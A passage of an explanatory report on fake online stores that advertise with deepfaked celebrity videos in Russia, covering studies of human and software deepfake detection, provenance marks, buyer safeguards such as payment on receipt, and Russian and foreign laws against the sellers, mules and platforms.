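Shoppers can usually hear the video as well as see it, and may know how the celebrity talks. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) had both advantages. The 195 adults, aged 21 to 40, each watched four videos from a set of 20 in which public figures speak, mostly for less than a minute. They recognised 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real videos. That is better than in the muted test, but the deepfakes came from public sources such as YouTube, so some participants may have seen them before.

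Confidence didn't help Chen and Goh's participants tell deepfakes from real videos. They rated their confidence at 3.56 out of 5 for deepfakes and 3.57 for real videos. They correctly identified 84% of the deepfakes when they reported looking at details of the face, but only 48% when they relied on production quality. Looking at the face may not have caused the better results, because people may mention the face when they have already seen something wrong with it. Still, a shopper has little reason to trust an advertisement because it looks professional.

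*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test in which people judged whether a speaker was really the person named. They were right about 73% of the fake videos, but only 24 people took part, and their accuracy varied a lot between easy and difficult fakes.

Cloned voices are at least as hard to recognise. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on real and generated faces and voices. Participants correctly judged 65.5% of the still faces but only 54.0% of the voices, which they could play only once. Guessing would give 50%. Participants' confidence in their judgement of a voice did not predict whether they were right.

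For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people. A group of 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones as artificial and 67.4% of the real voices as real. Another 304 listeners, who didn't know that any of the voices were artificial, heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When a pair contained a clone and its original, they judged it to be the same person about 80% of the time.

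The second test is closer to hearing a celebrity in an advertisement, because viewers normally wonder who is speaking, not whether a computer made the voice. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study found short, scripted recordings harder to judge, and most advertisements are both. But the speakers were strangers to them, and a fan might notice that a celebrity's voice is slightly wrong.

Earlier research on how well people spot deepfakes produced very mixed results. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which accuracy with video deepfakes ranged from 58% to 89%, and one in which it fell to 25% for very difficult fakes. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers, cited by Shykula and colleagues, human performance was near chance. Nearly all of this research used fakes made with older software.

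Most of these results probably overstate how well shoppers can spot fakes, because the participants knew that some of the material was fake and were looking for it, whereas someone scrolling past an ad for a cheap phone is probably looking at the price. Ivory and colleagues note that people normally tend to assume that what they see and hear is real, so they may be substantially worse at detecting fakes in everyday life.

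### Detection software

A suspicious buyer could upload the advertisement to a deepfake detector. Many detectors do very well on researchers' standard test sets but much worse on videos found online.

Researchers often use a score called AUC to measure how well software distinguishes fake videos from real ones. AUC is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

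*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video that people had flagged on social media or a free detection site as possibly fake. Three open-source detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on these videos, down from between 0.87 and 0.96 on their original test data. The best commercial detector was right 78% of the time and caught 77% of the fakes. The paper estimates that trained analysts would be right at least 90% of the time. These videos are harder to judge than those in an average social media feed, because people often submitted ones they couldn't judge themselves.

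A soundtrack and Russian speech both make detection harder in an advertisement. Even after extra training on the new material, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate when there was background music and about 7% less accurate on languages other than English.

Commercial tools also did poorly on political videos from social media. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 173 videos and found accuracy between 44.5% and 77.3%. About four-fifths of the videos were fake, so labeling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three tools. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98%, but four of the image and video tools in the study scored below 65%.

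Many buyers would probably ask an AI assistant instead. In the same study, GPT-5 reached an AUC of 0.85 on the videos, higher than any of the three commercial tools, but only 69% of its yes-or-no answers were right. Lin and colleagues ran the commercial tests in September 2025, and assistants have improved a lot since then, so they may do better now.

Much of the difficulty in detecting fake videos comes from new video generators. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of altered faces. One scored 0.94 on a set of face swaps and talking faces but 0.50 on the new videos, where the best of the nine scored 0.70. After the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one recent generator, its score rose above 0.93 for three of the four commercial generators. But clips from a second generator hardly changed the average score, and clips from a third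 lowered it.

Detection software can find traces that people can't see. Several detectors scored around 0.8 on the LTX clips that the volunteers couldn't tell from real footage. But a detector needs suitable, recent training material, and a buyer can't tell whether it has had any. Detectors are therefore more useful to a platform, which can update them and combine their results with other evidence about the advertiser.

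### How often a flagged advertisement is fake

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms if few of the videos it checks are fake. Suppose 20 of 1,000 advertisements contain a faked video, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would correctly flag 18 advertisements and wrongly flag 98.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked | 18 | 2 | 20 |
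| Not faked | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged advertisements, or 15.5%, are fakes. The general formula is

$$P = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1 - b)}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged advertisements that are fake, $b$ is the share of all advertisements that are fake (here 0.02), $s$ is the share of fakes that the detector catches (0.9) and $f$ is the share of other advertisements that it wrongly flags (0.1).

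The result depends heavily on $b$, the share of tested advertisements that are fake. If a buyer tests only advertisements that already look suspicious, and half of those are fake, then 90% of the ones the same detector flags will be fake. A detector is therefore more useful after other checks.

An advertisement that the detector doesn't flag has about a 0.2% chance of being fake in this example, down from 2%. The store could still be fake, because a fake store that advertises with an ordinary photograph of a phone would also pass the test.

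Real detectors can do far worse than the one in the example. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors at settings that wrongly flagged 5% of real videos. On average, they caught 6.0% to 7.5% of videos from open-source generators and 2.8% to 6.4% of those from closed ones. At these rates, the detector in the example would catch one or perhaps two of the 20 fakes and raise 49 false alarms. Flagging 5% of the advertisements at random would do about as well. But the test used videos of crisis events, so the rates could differ for celebrities' faces.

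### Provenance marks

A provenance mark can show how a video was made, so nobody has to judge it by its appearance. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes the main methods. One is a signed record in the file, usually in a format called C2PA, which can list the camera or program that made the video and any later edits. If anyone changes the record, the cryptographic signature no longer matches. Another is an invisible watermark, made of tiny changes to the picture or sound that software can read.

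A valid mark that names an AI generator shows that AI made or altered the video. A missing mark doesn't show whether a video is fake, because both fake and legitimate videos can lack one. Fraudsters can use downloadable software that adds no mark, and commercial generators don't always add a visible one. Shykula and colleagues used a paid service to obtain clips without visible watermarks from four commercial generators.

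A signed record may also disappear when somebody takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). A watermark holds less information but can survive longer, and may lead back to a full record stored elsewhere. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that people can easily strip a signed record from a file before posting it. A missing record would be suspicious only if nearly all files, including ordinary recordings, carried one.

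A valid record doesn't prove that an offer is honest. Young and colleagues explain that the viewer still has to decide whether to trust whoever signed it. They also warn of attacks that make real material look artificial, or the reverse.

A simpler way to check a celebrity's endorsement is to look for the same offer on the celebrity's own accounts or the manufacturer's website, since companies usually publicize the endorsements they pay for. This check isn't conclusive, because some real campaigns are small and fraudsters sometimes hijack accounts, but it takes a minute and works equally well however realistic the fake video is.

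### The signs of a fake store

On 31 October the ministry listed signs of a fake store that are unrelated to the video. According to RT, they include low prices, missing contact details, no information about the seller, and no option of delivery by courier or to a pick-up point.

Of these signs, the October warning mentions only the low price, not whether the stores named a seller or offered a courier. Buyers are also least willing to heed this sign, because the low price is what attracts them. Real shops have sales too, so anyone who avoided every large discount would miss some genuine ones.

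Seller details are easy to fake, and some fake stores copy them from real businesses, so a company name alone doesn't show that a store is genuine. A buyer can look the company up in the state register, find its telephone number somewhere other than the store's website, and call to ask whether the store belongs to it. If the store names no company, the buyer can rule it out without further checks.

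The delivery options are hardly more reliable as a check. A fake store that takes payment in advance can list courier delivery on its order form without ever sending anything. Fraudsters can also read the ministry's list and avoid the signs on it. Any one of these signs is a good reason to leave a store, but a store with none of them may still be fake.

Vilnius police's *How to avoid unpleasant surprises when shopping online?* (2025) advises buyers not to pay in advance for a suspiciously cheap item. This rule is more practical because buyers can follow it without working out whether the bargain is real. The police also advise against transfers to private accounts.

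### Reviews

The ministry advises people to read reviews on independent sites. This avoids a store's reviews of itself but doesn't help during the first month, when even a careful search would find no honest complaint about a missing phone.

Fraudsters can post fake praise, so good reviews are weak evidence, especially if they all appeared within a few weeks. Bad reviews are stronger evidence, although competitors can fake those too. A single detailed complaint about a parcel stuck at customs should be enough to deter a buyer.

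The most useful check is the age of a store's reviews on an independent site. If buyers reported a year ago that their phones had arrived, the store has probably operated for far longer than one round of promised deliveries would take. Fraudsters can post praise there, but they usually can't backdate it.

This test works badly for new shops, because even honest ones have no old reviews. It also helps little against a large network that keeps opening stores under new names. A buyer who finds no old reviews has no evidence that the store ever delivered anything, but that doesn't prove the store is fake.

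### Payment on receipt

Paying on receipt protects buyers from the scheme described in the October warning, even if the video convinces them that the store is real.

Paying on delivery doesn't guarantee that the parcel contains what the buyer ordered, however. *Trend Alert* (2025), from the International Trademark Association, which represents brand owners, describes counterfeiters who sell only by cash on delivery. They buy social media advertisements, some with a well-known retailer's name or logo, that lead to websites offering improbable discounts on goods such as consumer electronics, power tools and watches. The association found these sites in several European and Asian countries, but its list does not include Russia.

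The sites look a lot like the fake stores in the Russian warning. Some estimated delivery at 20 working days, and many gave missing or contradictory contact details. Some claimed to use cash on delivery to prevent fraud. The association explains that this familiar way of paying makes buyers less suspicious and lets sellers avoid payment companies' checks. It gives no figures for victims or losses, so the alert doesn't show how common the method is.

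The protection therefore depends on whether the buyer can open the parcel before paying. If the buyer must pay first, the seller can put anything in the box. If the courier or pick-up point allows an inspection, the buyer can switch the phone on and compare its serial number with the manufacturer's records. A quick inspection would reveal a box with no phone in it, but it might miss a good counterfeit.

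Cash on delivery is still better than full prepayment, even for a sealed box. The seller has to buy and send something for every order, which costs money and leaves the courier company with a record of the sender. Fraudsters may try to avoid this by asking for a "delivery fee" first. The buyer can lose that fee, but it's usually much less than the price of the phone.

### Protected payment

With a protected payment, the buyer still pays before the phone arrives, but the service returns the money if the phone never comes. This suits orders from a seller in another city or country, who may reasonably not want to send an expensive phone before being paid.

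Paying through a service with buyer protection would normally stop the October scheme, but a buyer can still be tricked into paying outside it. The seller may send a link to a copy of a real payment service, which sends the money straight to the fraudsters. A seller on a real marketplace may offer a further discount for a direct transfer, which the protection doesn't cover. A buyer can avoid both problems by opening the service's own app or website and paying there, never through a link from the seller.

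A service may release the money automatically if the buyer hasn't complained by a deadline. A month's wait and an excuse about customs could use up that time, and the buyer might agree to a later delivery date without extending the protection. The buyer should find out before paying when the protection ends, and open any dispute before that date, whatever the seller says.

An ordinary card payment to a merchant protects the buyer less, because the buyer can only dispute it afterwards. A transfer to a private person's card has neither safeguard.

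### Pressure to hurry

The ministry also tells buyers to ignore phrases such as "the offer ends in an hour". This is good advice, but waiting does little by itself, because the store is designed to look normal for a month and will probably look much the same the next day.

Waiting gives the buyer time to look up the company, search for old reviews or show the offer to somebody else. It can also expose a false countdown. If an offer that was about to end yesterday still has an hour left today, the store lied about the deadline. Some real shops also use false countdowns, so this doesn't prove that the phone doesn't exist.

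### Whether warnings change what people do

This advice helps only if people remember it when they are about to pay. The research is somewhat encouraging, but most of it doesn't measure purchases from fake stores.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 people in the United States: written tips, visual examples, a game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how AI makes deepfakes. The lessons improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, without making them trust real images less. The experiment used only still images and did not test whether anyone would refuse to buy something.

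An older field experiment by Scheibe and colleagues, *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), came closer to testing behaviour. It warned past fraud victims about a scam, then tried a mock scam on them by telephone two or four weeks later. The warnings made people less likely to accept the offer outright, even when the warning had been about a different scam. This is encouraging for the ministry, which warns about a new kind of fraud every few days, but a personal warning probably has more effect than a Telegram post.

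The timing of a warning may matter as much as its content. A person who reads a warning in October may have forgotten it by the November sales, while a bank can warn customers as they make the transfer. The Bank of Russia's figure that 60% of customers avoided the fraudsters during the two-day pause is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the pause also gave people time to think and the Bank of Russia had no comparison group.

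If people learn from a warning mainly that celebrity videos may be fake, they may look for unnatural lip movements and feel safe when they find none. The advice about payment still works even if a video fools them.

### The checks in order of usefulness

This ranking is a judgement about the scheme in the October warning, in which the store takes full payment and sends nothing. The order would be different for other frauds. For example, checking the web address would rank near the top against a site that steals card details.

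| Rank | Check | What it would have stopped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay only after opening the parcel | The whole loss | Many sellers won't agree, and a good counterfeit may pass |
| 2 | Use protected payment through the service's own app or website | The whole loss, if the buyer complains in time | Deadlines and copies of payment pages |
| 3 | Refuse to prepay an unfamiliar store for a steep discount | The purchase | The buyer gives up some real bargains |
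| 4 | Look up the company and call it on an independently found number | Purchases from stores with invented or borrowed identities | A registered company can also cheat |
| 5 | Look for independent reviews older than the promised delivery time | Purchases from most new fake stores | Honest new shops fail too |
| 6 | Wait a day | Nothing directly, but it allows other checks | The store still looks normal the next day |
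| 7 | Look for the offer on the celebrity's own accounts | Some purchases that depend on the endorsement | Useless if there is no celebrity |
| 8 | Examine the video by eye, with software or for a provenance mark | Some purchases after a faked video | Misses good fakes, and useless if there is no fake |

Payment on receipt ranks slightly above protected payment because the buyer has no deadline to remember and no money to recover. For a sealed parcel, protected payment should rank first, since a service that accepts complaints about counterfeits may protect the buyer better than a courier who has already taken the cash.

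A fake store will usually refuse both of the first two methods or try to talk the buyer out of them. The third check is then decisive, and it requires no knowledge of companies, reviews or AI. It matters more than looking up the seller because a fraudster using a real company's name still can't take a prepayment from a buyer who refuses to make one.

Checking the video comes last partly because people and software miss many fakes. Some of the stores may also not use faked videos, so even a perfect deepfake detector would not stop a buyer from paying them the full price.

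## What the law can do about the sellers, the videos and the advertisements

Taking payment for a phone with no intention of sending it is already a crime in Russia, whether or not the seller used a deepfake to advertise it. Renting out the bank card that receives the money is also a crime, and using a celebrity's face in an advertisement without consent is unlawful. Proposals to punish crimes more heavily when they involve AI appear not to have become law by December 2026. The penalties and thresholds below follow the 2025 text of the Russian codes, which parliament amends often.

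### The seller

Article 159 of the Criminal Code defines fraud as stealing property, or gaining the right to it, by deception or abuse of trust. To convict the sellers behind a fake store, a prosecutor has to prove that they lied, that the buyer paid because of the lie, and that they did not intend to deliver when they took the money. Intent is the hardest of these to prove, because an honest shop can also fail to deliver if it goes bankrupt or a parcel gets stuck at customs. In its guidance on fraud, Resolution No. 48 of 2017, the Supreme Court tells judges to look at evidence such as forged documents or an obvious inability to deliver, and warns that no single sign proves intent. The Court also treats theft through fake online shops as ordinary fraud, not as the separate offence of computer fraud.

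The maximum sentence depends on the amount and on how organised the sellers were.

| Circumstances | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Basic offence, above 2,500 roubles | 2 years |
| A group acting by agreement, or significant damage to the buyer (at least 5,000 roubles, depending on the buyer's means) | 5 years |
| More than 250,000 roubles | 6 years |
| An organised group, or more than 1 million roubles | 10 years |

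Courts can add up several thefts if the thieves used the same method and meant to take a large sum overall. At 54,000 roubles a phone, the invented store would take more than a million roubles by its nineteenth order, on its first day. Its operators could therefore face ten years in prison even without a special rule about AI.

Article 23.1 of the Law on the Protection of Consumer Rights lets a buyer whose prepaid goods are late demand the money back, plus 0.5% of the prepayment for each day of delay. For the 54,000-rouble phone, that is 270 roubles a day until the penalty equals the price after 200 days. Article 26.1 is more useful here because it lets anyone who buys at a distance cancel at any time before delivery, and gives the seller ten days to return the money.

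So a buyer who becomes suspicious in the first week doesn't have to wait out the month or listen to the story about customs. An honest shop has to refund a cancelled order, and if the seller refuses, the buyer can show the refusal to the bank and the police weeks before the parcel is late. But cancelling won't get the money back if nobody can find the seller.

A buyer who prepaid through a marketplace can in some cases claim the money from the marketplace itself. From 1 October 2026, a law on the platform economy (No. 289-FZ), which parliament passed in 2025, also requires large marketplaces to check their sellers. Neither rule helps someone who transferred money to a store with its own website.

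### The money mule

Law No. 176-FZ, in force since 5 July 2025, extended Article 187 of the Criminal Code to money mules. A person who hands over their own card or account access to someone else for a reward, to be used for unlawful transfers, faces up to three years in prison. The same penalty applies to a person who makes the transfers themselves on someone else's instructions. People who collect other people's cards for this purpose face up to six years in prison and a fine of up to a million roubles.

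First-time offenders can avoid liability if they help investigators and name the people they dealt with. This exemption may do more against fake stores than the prison terms, because the mule is often the only participant whose real name is in a bank's records.

On 20 October 2026, a week before the warning about fake stores, Interior Minister Vladimir Kolokoltsev said that the number of teenagers involved in cybercrime had risen by 30% since the start of the year, and by 10% for grave and especially grave cybercrimes. Kommersant reports that he linked the trend partly to the new liability for handing over payment instruments and phone numbers. That is a sensible reading, because making common behaviour a crime raises the number of offenders even if nobody behaves differently. The 30% rise therefore doesn't measure how many more teenagers are renting out their cards, but it does suggest that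 the police are using the new rules, including against teenagers.

On 30 September the digital ministry published about 20 proposals for further measures, called "Antifraud 3.0", for consultation. According to Vesti, one would create a database of people who give fraudsters their phone numbers or their login details for information systems.

### The celebrity

Article 152.1 of the Civil Code prohibits publishing or using a person's image without their consent. It covers photographs, videos and works of art that show the person, so a recognisable deepfake very probably counts, although the Code doesn't mention AI. Public figures have to tolerate more than other people, but the Supreme Court's Resolution No. 25 of 2015 requires their consent when the only purpose of using their image is profit. An advertisement for discounted phones clearly meets that test. The celebrity can demand that the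 video be taken down, ask a court to forbid further use, and claim compensation for moral harm.

The best-known Russian judgment on a deepfake advertisement protected the video's owner rather than the celebrity depicted. In case A40-200471/2023, a Moscow commercial court awarded a company 500,000 roubles because another company had used its promotional video, which contained a deepfake of Keanu Reeves, without permission. The defendant argued that a deepfake isn't a protected work, but the court disagreed because people had written, filmed and edited it. The dispute was about copyright, so it didn't settle whether Reeves could have objected. The judgment suggests that a broadcaster might also have a claim if fraudsters altered its interview to make a lip-sync advertisement.

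The Civil Code has an article on images but none on the voice. Khokhlova (2025), in *Уголовно-правовые и цивилистические аспекты охраны голоса*, notes that synthesised voices are unregulated. A bill that does not appear to have passed would protect the voice as a personal right. Budnik (2025), in *Просодия как элемент правовой охраны голоса гражданина*, discusses whether that protection should extend to prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. This matters because a good clone copies a person's manner of speaking as well as the sound of their voice.

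In April 2026 the Duma passed a consent rule that covers voices, but it applies only to election campaigns, and shops have no equivalent rule to follow. Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigners need a citizen's written consent before they use an AI-made version of that person's image or voice.

The gap matters less for celebrity videos because they show a face, which is enough for a claim. Protecting the voice would add more in cases like the teachers' cloned voices, where the victim only hears the speaker.

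### The advertiser and the platform

Article 5 of the Law on Advertising, No. 38-FZ, bans false statements about a product's price, discounts, availability and delivery, as well as false claims that somebody has recommended the product. A single advertisement of the kind described in the October warning could break all of these rules.

The fines are small compared with the profits. Under Article 14.3 of the Code of Administrative Offences, a company that breaks the advertising rules pays 100,000 to 500,000 roubles, and a private person pays 2,000 to 2,500. The invented store would earn back the largest fine in about half a day. FAS can fine only an advertiser it can identify.

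Under Article 38, the advertiser is liable for false claims, while the distributor, meaning whoever shows the advertisement, is liable for other breaches, such as advertising banned goods. A distributor may ask the advertiser for documents that support the claims, but has no general duty to find out whether the phone exists. A platform that shows a fake store's advertisement will therefore usually not have to pay anything under this law, and the buyer has no obvious claim against it.

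The celebrity can also demand the video's removal under the Civil Code. A court can declare a page's contents prohibited, and Roskomnadzor then adds the page to its blocking register. This is less effective against a network that opens new stores every day, because it can move to new pages before the court hears the case.

### Heavier penalties for crimes committed with AI

Several Russian bodies proposed tougher punishment in 2026, and their proposals are easy to confuse.

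On 14 July members of the nationalist party LDPR introduced bill No. 1288702-8, which would add an item to Article 63 of the Criminal Code, the list of circumstances that make a sentence heavier. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the item would cover AI-made recordings and images of invented people, and of real people saying or doing things they did not. It would therefore cover both a faked film star and an AI-generated craftsman selling nonexistent cardigans.

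Two weeks later it became known that the Investigative Committee, which investigates serious crimes, had a draft of its own. BFM.ru's *VPN и нейросети станут отягчающим обстоятельством при совершении преступлений* (2026) quotes the wording, which covers any crime committed with information and communication technologies, "including" AI. This would cover every fake store, with or without a deepfake, because every fake store has a website. Ilyukhin's *Закон об отягчении приговора за преступления с ИИ и VPN могут принять* (2026) reports that Anton Tkachev, a senior member of the Duma's information policy committee, said the measure could pass in the autumn and would not affect lawful use of AI. Tkachev thought it should apply to technologies that help criminals hide their traces or get around security systems, which is much narrower than the quoted wording.

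Vedomosti reported on 12 August that a bill to increase liability for crimes involving AI and deepfakes had reached the Duma. It may be the Investigative Committee's draft or a different one. Moskva 24 reported that in September the Interior Ministry proposed making the use of AI an aggravating circumstance, but the proposal concerned defamation.

Supporters of these measures mostly argue that deepfakes make crimes easier. Vladimir Vedernikov, a department head at the Justice Ministry, said in June that a faked voice or video makes a criminal much more likely to convince the victim. He also wanted everyone involved to be liable, including whoever made the deepfake and whoever profited from it. Parlamentskaya Gazeta reports that Senator Artem Sheikin accepted that deliberately using AI to increase the scale of a crime could justify a heavier sentence, but wanted precise conditions for this.

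Rossiyskaya Gazeta summarises the objections from the government and the Supreme Court. The government pointed out that no other Russian law regulates deepfakes, so judges would have to apply a criminal rule whose main term has no settled meaning. It had made similar objections to earlier bills in 2024 and 2025. The Supreme Court noted that very few criminal cases involve AI, and suggested adding deepfakes to the provisions on particular crimes, such as fraud, instead of to the general list.

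Under the Supreme Court's distinction, an item in Article 63 only gives the judge a reason to sentence towards the upper end of the existing range, while a feature written into Article 159 could create a new range with a higher maximum. Ukraine's parliament has a bill of the second kind. The *Informational Reference on the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2026), from the Verkhovna Rada's Research Service, describes an amendment to the Ukrainian article on fraud to cover fraud through information and communication systems or AI systems.

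Neither version would change much for fake stores. Members of an organised group can already get ten years, and people who knowingly make a deepfake for a fraud can already be accomplices under the general rules on complicity. The buyer of a missing phone loses 54,000 roubles whether the sellers generated a video of an actor or stole a photograph, so it is hard to see why using the video should bring a longer sentence. The best argument for the bills is that deepfakes let fraudsters deceive more people at once, but the law can base sentences directly on the number of victims and the money they lost. A longer maximum sentence also does nothing about sellers the police never find.

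### Compulsory labels

Another group of proposals would require people to label AI-generated material. The Duma rejected one such bill, No. 1069302-8 on videos, on 10 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia*. The Duma's information policy committee had recommended the rejection in April. Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026) reports that the committee's deputy chairman, Anton Gorelikin, objected that 90% of the internet would need labels while scammers wouldn't label anything. He was right about the scammers, though the 90% is surely rhetoric.

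A month later, on 8 July, the Duma passed a general law on AI. Its text is more modest than Rossiyskaya Gazeta's description of a law containing tools to protect Russians from deepfakes. Thotahewage and Tarasenko's *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026) says the law makes labelling a right of the person using the AI model, not a duty. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the presidential council on civil legislation had criticised the original draft, and that the version which passed is a framework that mainly offers incentives to developers. The president had not yet signed the law on 20 July. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia* gives 1 September 2026 as the date it took effect, and the part on labelling follows on 1 March 2027.

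On 18 August Communist members tried again with a bill that puts the labelling duty on whoever provides access to large AI models, RIA Novosti reports. This addresses part of Gorelikin's objection, because the generator's operator would have to add the label instead of the fraudster.

The Communist bill would still leave much uncovered. The July law defines a large model as one that has at least a billion parameters, can do many different tasks and can serve as the basis for other software. If the bill relies on the same definition, it won't cover a program that only does lip-sync. It also wouldn't reach downloaded models, which have no operator on whom it could impose duties.

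Other countries have adopted compulsory labels. China has required both visible labels and labels hidden in the file since September 2025, and the European Union's requirement to disclose deepfakes was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026). Such rules may help platforms sort honest material automatically, but Gorelikin's point about scammers applies here too.

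The Russian measures stood as follows when officials or journalists last reported on them:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Consent for AI-made images and voices in election campaigns | Passed by the Duma, April 2026 |
| General AI law, with voluntary labelling | Passed; main part from 1 September 2026, labelling from 1 March 2027 |
| Compulsory labels on AI videos (No. 1069302-8) | Rejected, 10 June 2026 |
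| Compulsory labels from providers of large models | Bill, 18 August 2026 |
| Deepfakes as an aggravating circumstance (No. 1288702-8) | Bill, 14 July 2026; government and Supreme Court reserved |
| Any use of information technology, including AI, as an aggravating circumstance | Investigative Committee draft, July 2026 |
| AI as an aggravating circumstance in defamation | Interior Ministry proposal, September 2026 |
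| Protection of the voice in the Civil Code | Bill; apparently not passed |

Lawmakers also planned separate measures against deepfake fraud. The upper house approved a second package of anti-fraud rules on 17 June, and its deputy speaker, Nikolai Zhuravlev, told Vesti that he hoped to address deepfakes in a third package in the autumn. In an interview published by Parlamentskaya Gazeta on 3 December, Anatoly Aksakov, who chairs the Duma's financial markets committee, still spoke of that package as being in preparation.

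### Why so few cases reach a court

The Supreme Court's remark about the small number of AI cases is the best available evidence on Russian prosecutions. The October warning is consistent with it, since it named no defendant. There is no well-known Russian case in which a store's advertisement with a faked celebrity led to a conviction, a fine from FAS or a lawsuit by the celebrity.

This doesn't mean that the advertisements are rare. Investigators start from the money or the messages, which lead to the people nearest the victim. SecurityLab's *Голос вашей мамы в трубке может быть дипфейком* (2026) says of Vedernikov's proposal that police can fairly easily reach whoever called the victim or received the money, but have much more trouble finding the people who made the deepfake and shared out the proceeds. Where the store was only a website, there may be no caller at all, and the mule may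 know only a Telegram nickname.

If a store runs on a foreign server, the Russian police also need help from a foreign hosting company or government to find out who rented the server. Much of that cooperation with Western countries has broken down since 2022. Buyers are also scattered, so twenty people in twenty towns may each report a phone that never arrived to a different police station. Each report looks like a small case until somebody connects them through the same store or account. Until then, the police may record one offence that carries ten years as twenty separate offences that carry five years each.

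Since 2019, people with the same kind of claim have been able to bring a group action in a Russian court of general jurisdiction if at least 20 of them join. The invented store defrauds enough people in a day to meet that threshold, but a group action, like an ordinary lawsuit, needs a defendant.

Suing over one video takes a celebrity time and money, the advertisers are anonymous, and the next video may appear before the first hearing, so celebrities abroad have tended to sue the platform instead.

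In Germany, deepfake advertisements on Meta's platforms showed the doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen promoting weight-loss products. In March 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held that once Hirschhausen had reported one such video, Meta had to find and remove near-identical ones without waiting for a new complaint about each. In the United States, the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued Meta over fake investment advertisements that used his likeness. Meta invoked the law that usually protects platforms from liability for users' content, but in June 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case on that basis. The ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether Meta was liable.

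The German ruling deals with repeated videos better than anything in the Russian advertising law. But it protects the person in the video and does nothing for someone who has already paid for weight-loss pills or a phone.

### Where other countries put the duty

Taiwan's 2024 law against fraud requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers, state who paid for an advertisement and remove fraudulent advertisements after notice. A platform that fails to do so can be liable to victims together with the fraudster. In May 2025 the digital ministry fined Meta NT$1 million, roughly $33,000, because some advertisements lacked the required information. The fine was trivial for Meta, but the ministry reported a sizeable fall in impersonation advertisements.

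Britain requires banks to refund scam victims, including people who transfer money to fake stores. The payments regulator reported that victims got back about 86% of the eligible money lost in the rule's first three months. Russian banks return around 4% of what fraudsters take through fast payments and 10.5% of what they take by card, according to Aksakov's figures. A British bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim, which is nearly a fifth of the £550 lost in an average purchase scam. The platform that showed the advertisement pays nothing towards the refund, so the rule gives it no new reason to refuse such advertisements.

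In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on payment rules under which a platform that knowingly left fraudulent content up would have to compensate banks for refunding victims. The refunds are mainly for customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank, so a buyer who willingly paid a fake store may well not qualify.

The American NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over digital copies of their face and voice, and would place duties on both platforms and the people who make the copies. It was still pending in Congress in May 2026, according to Starling Lab. *$750.000 за дипфейк* (Antipov, 2026) presents it as a way for the Senate to destroy the hidden trade in AI fakes, with up to $750,000 at stake. That seems too hopeful when the makers are anonymous, but a platform that can be identified and made to pay would take such a sum seriously. Tennessee has had a similar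 state law, which explicitly protects the voice, since July 2024.

| Approach | Who has to act or pay | Likely effect on a fake store with a celebrity video |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The seller, the mule and the advertiser | Strong on paper, weak if nobody finds them |
| Taiwan | The platform | Fewer advertisements, and a solvent defendant for some buyers |
| Britain | The sending and receiving banks | Most buyers who paid by bank transfer get most of their money back |
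| NO FAKES Act (bill) | The maker of the copy and the platform | Removes the celebrity, but not necessarily the store |

Of these, Taiwan's approach seems the most useful addition to Russian law, because it takes effect before the buyer pays and applies to any fake store, whether or not its advertisements show a celebrity. Its drawbacks are that small honest advertisers have to prove who they are, and that platforms worried about liability will reject some of them by mistake. Russia already registers online advertisements, so part of the necessary system exists. Jurisdiction is the harder problem, because a duty to verify advertisers is difficult to enforce against foreign platforms that Russia has restricted and that many Russians still use.
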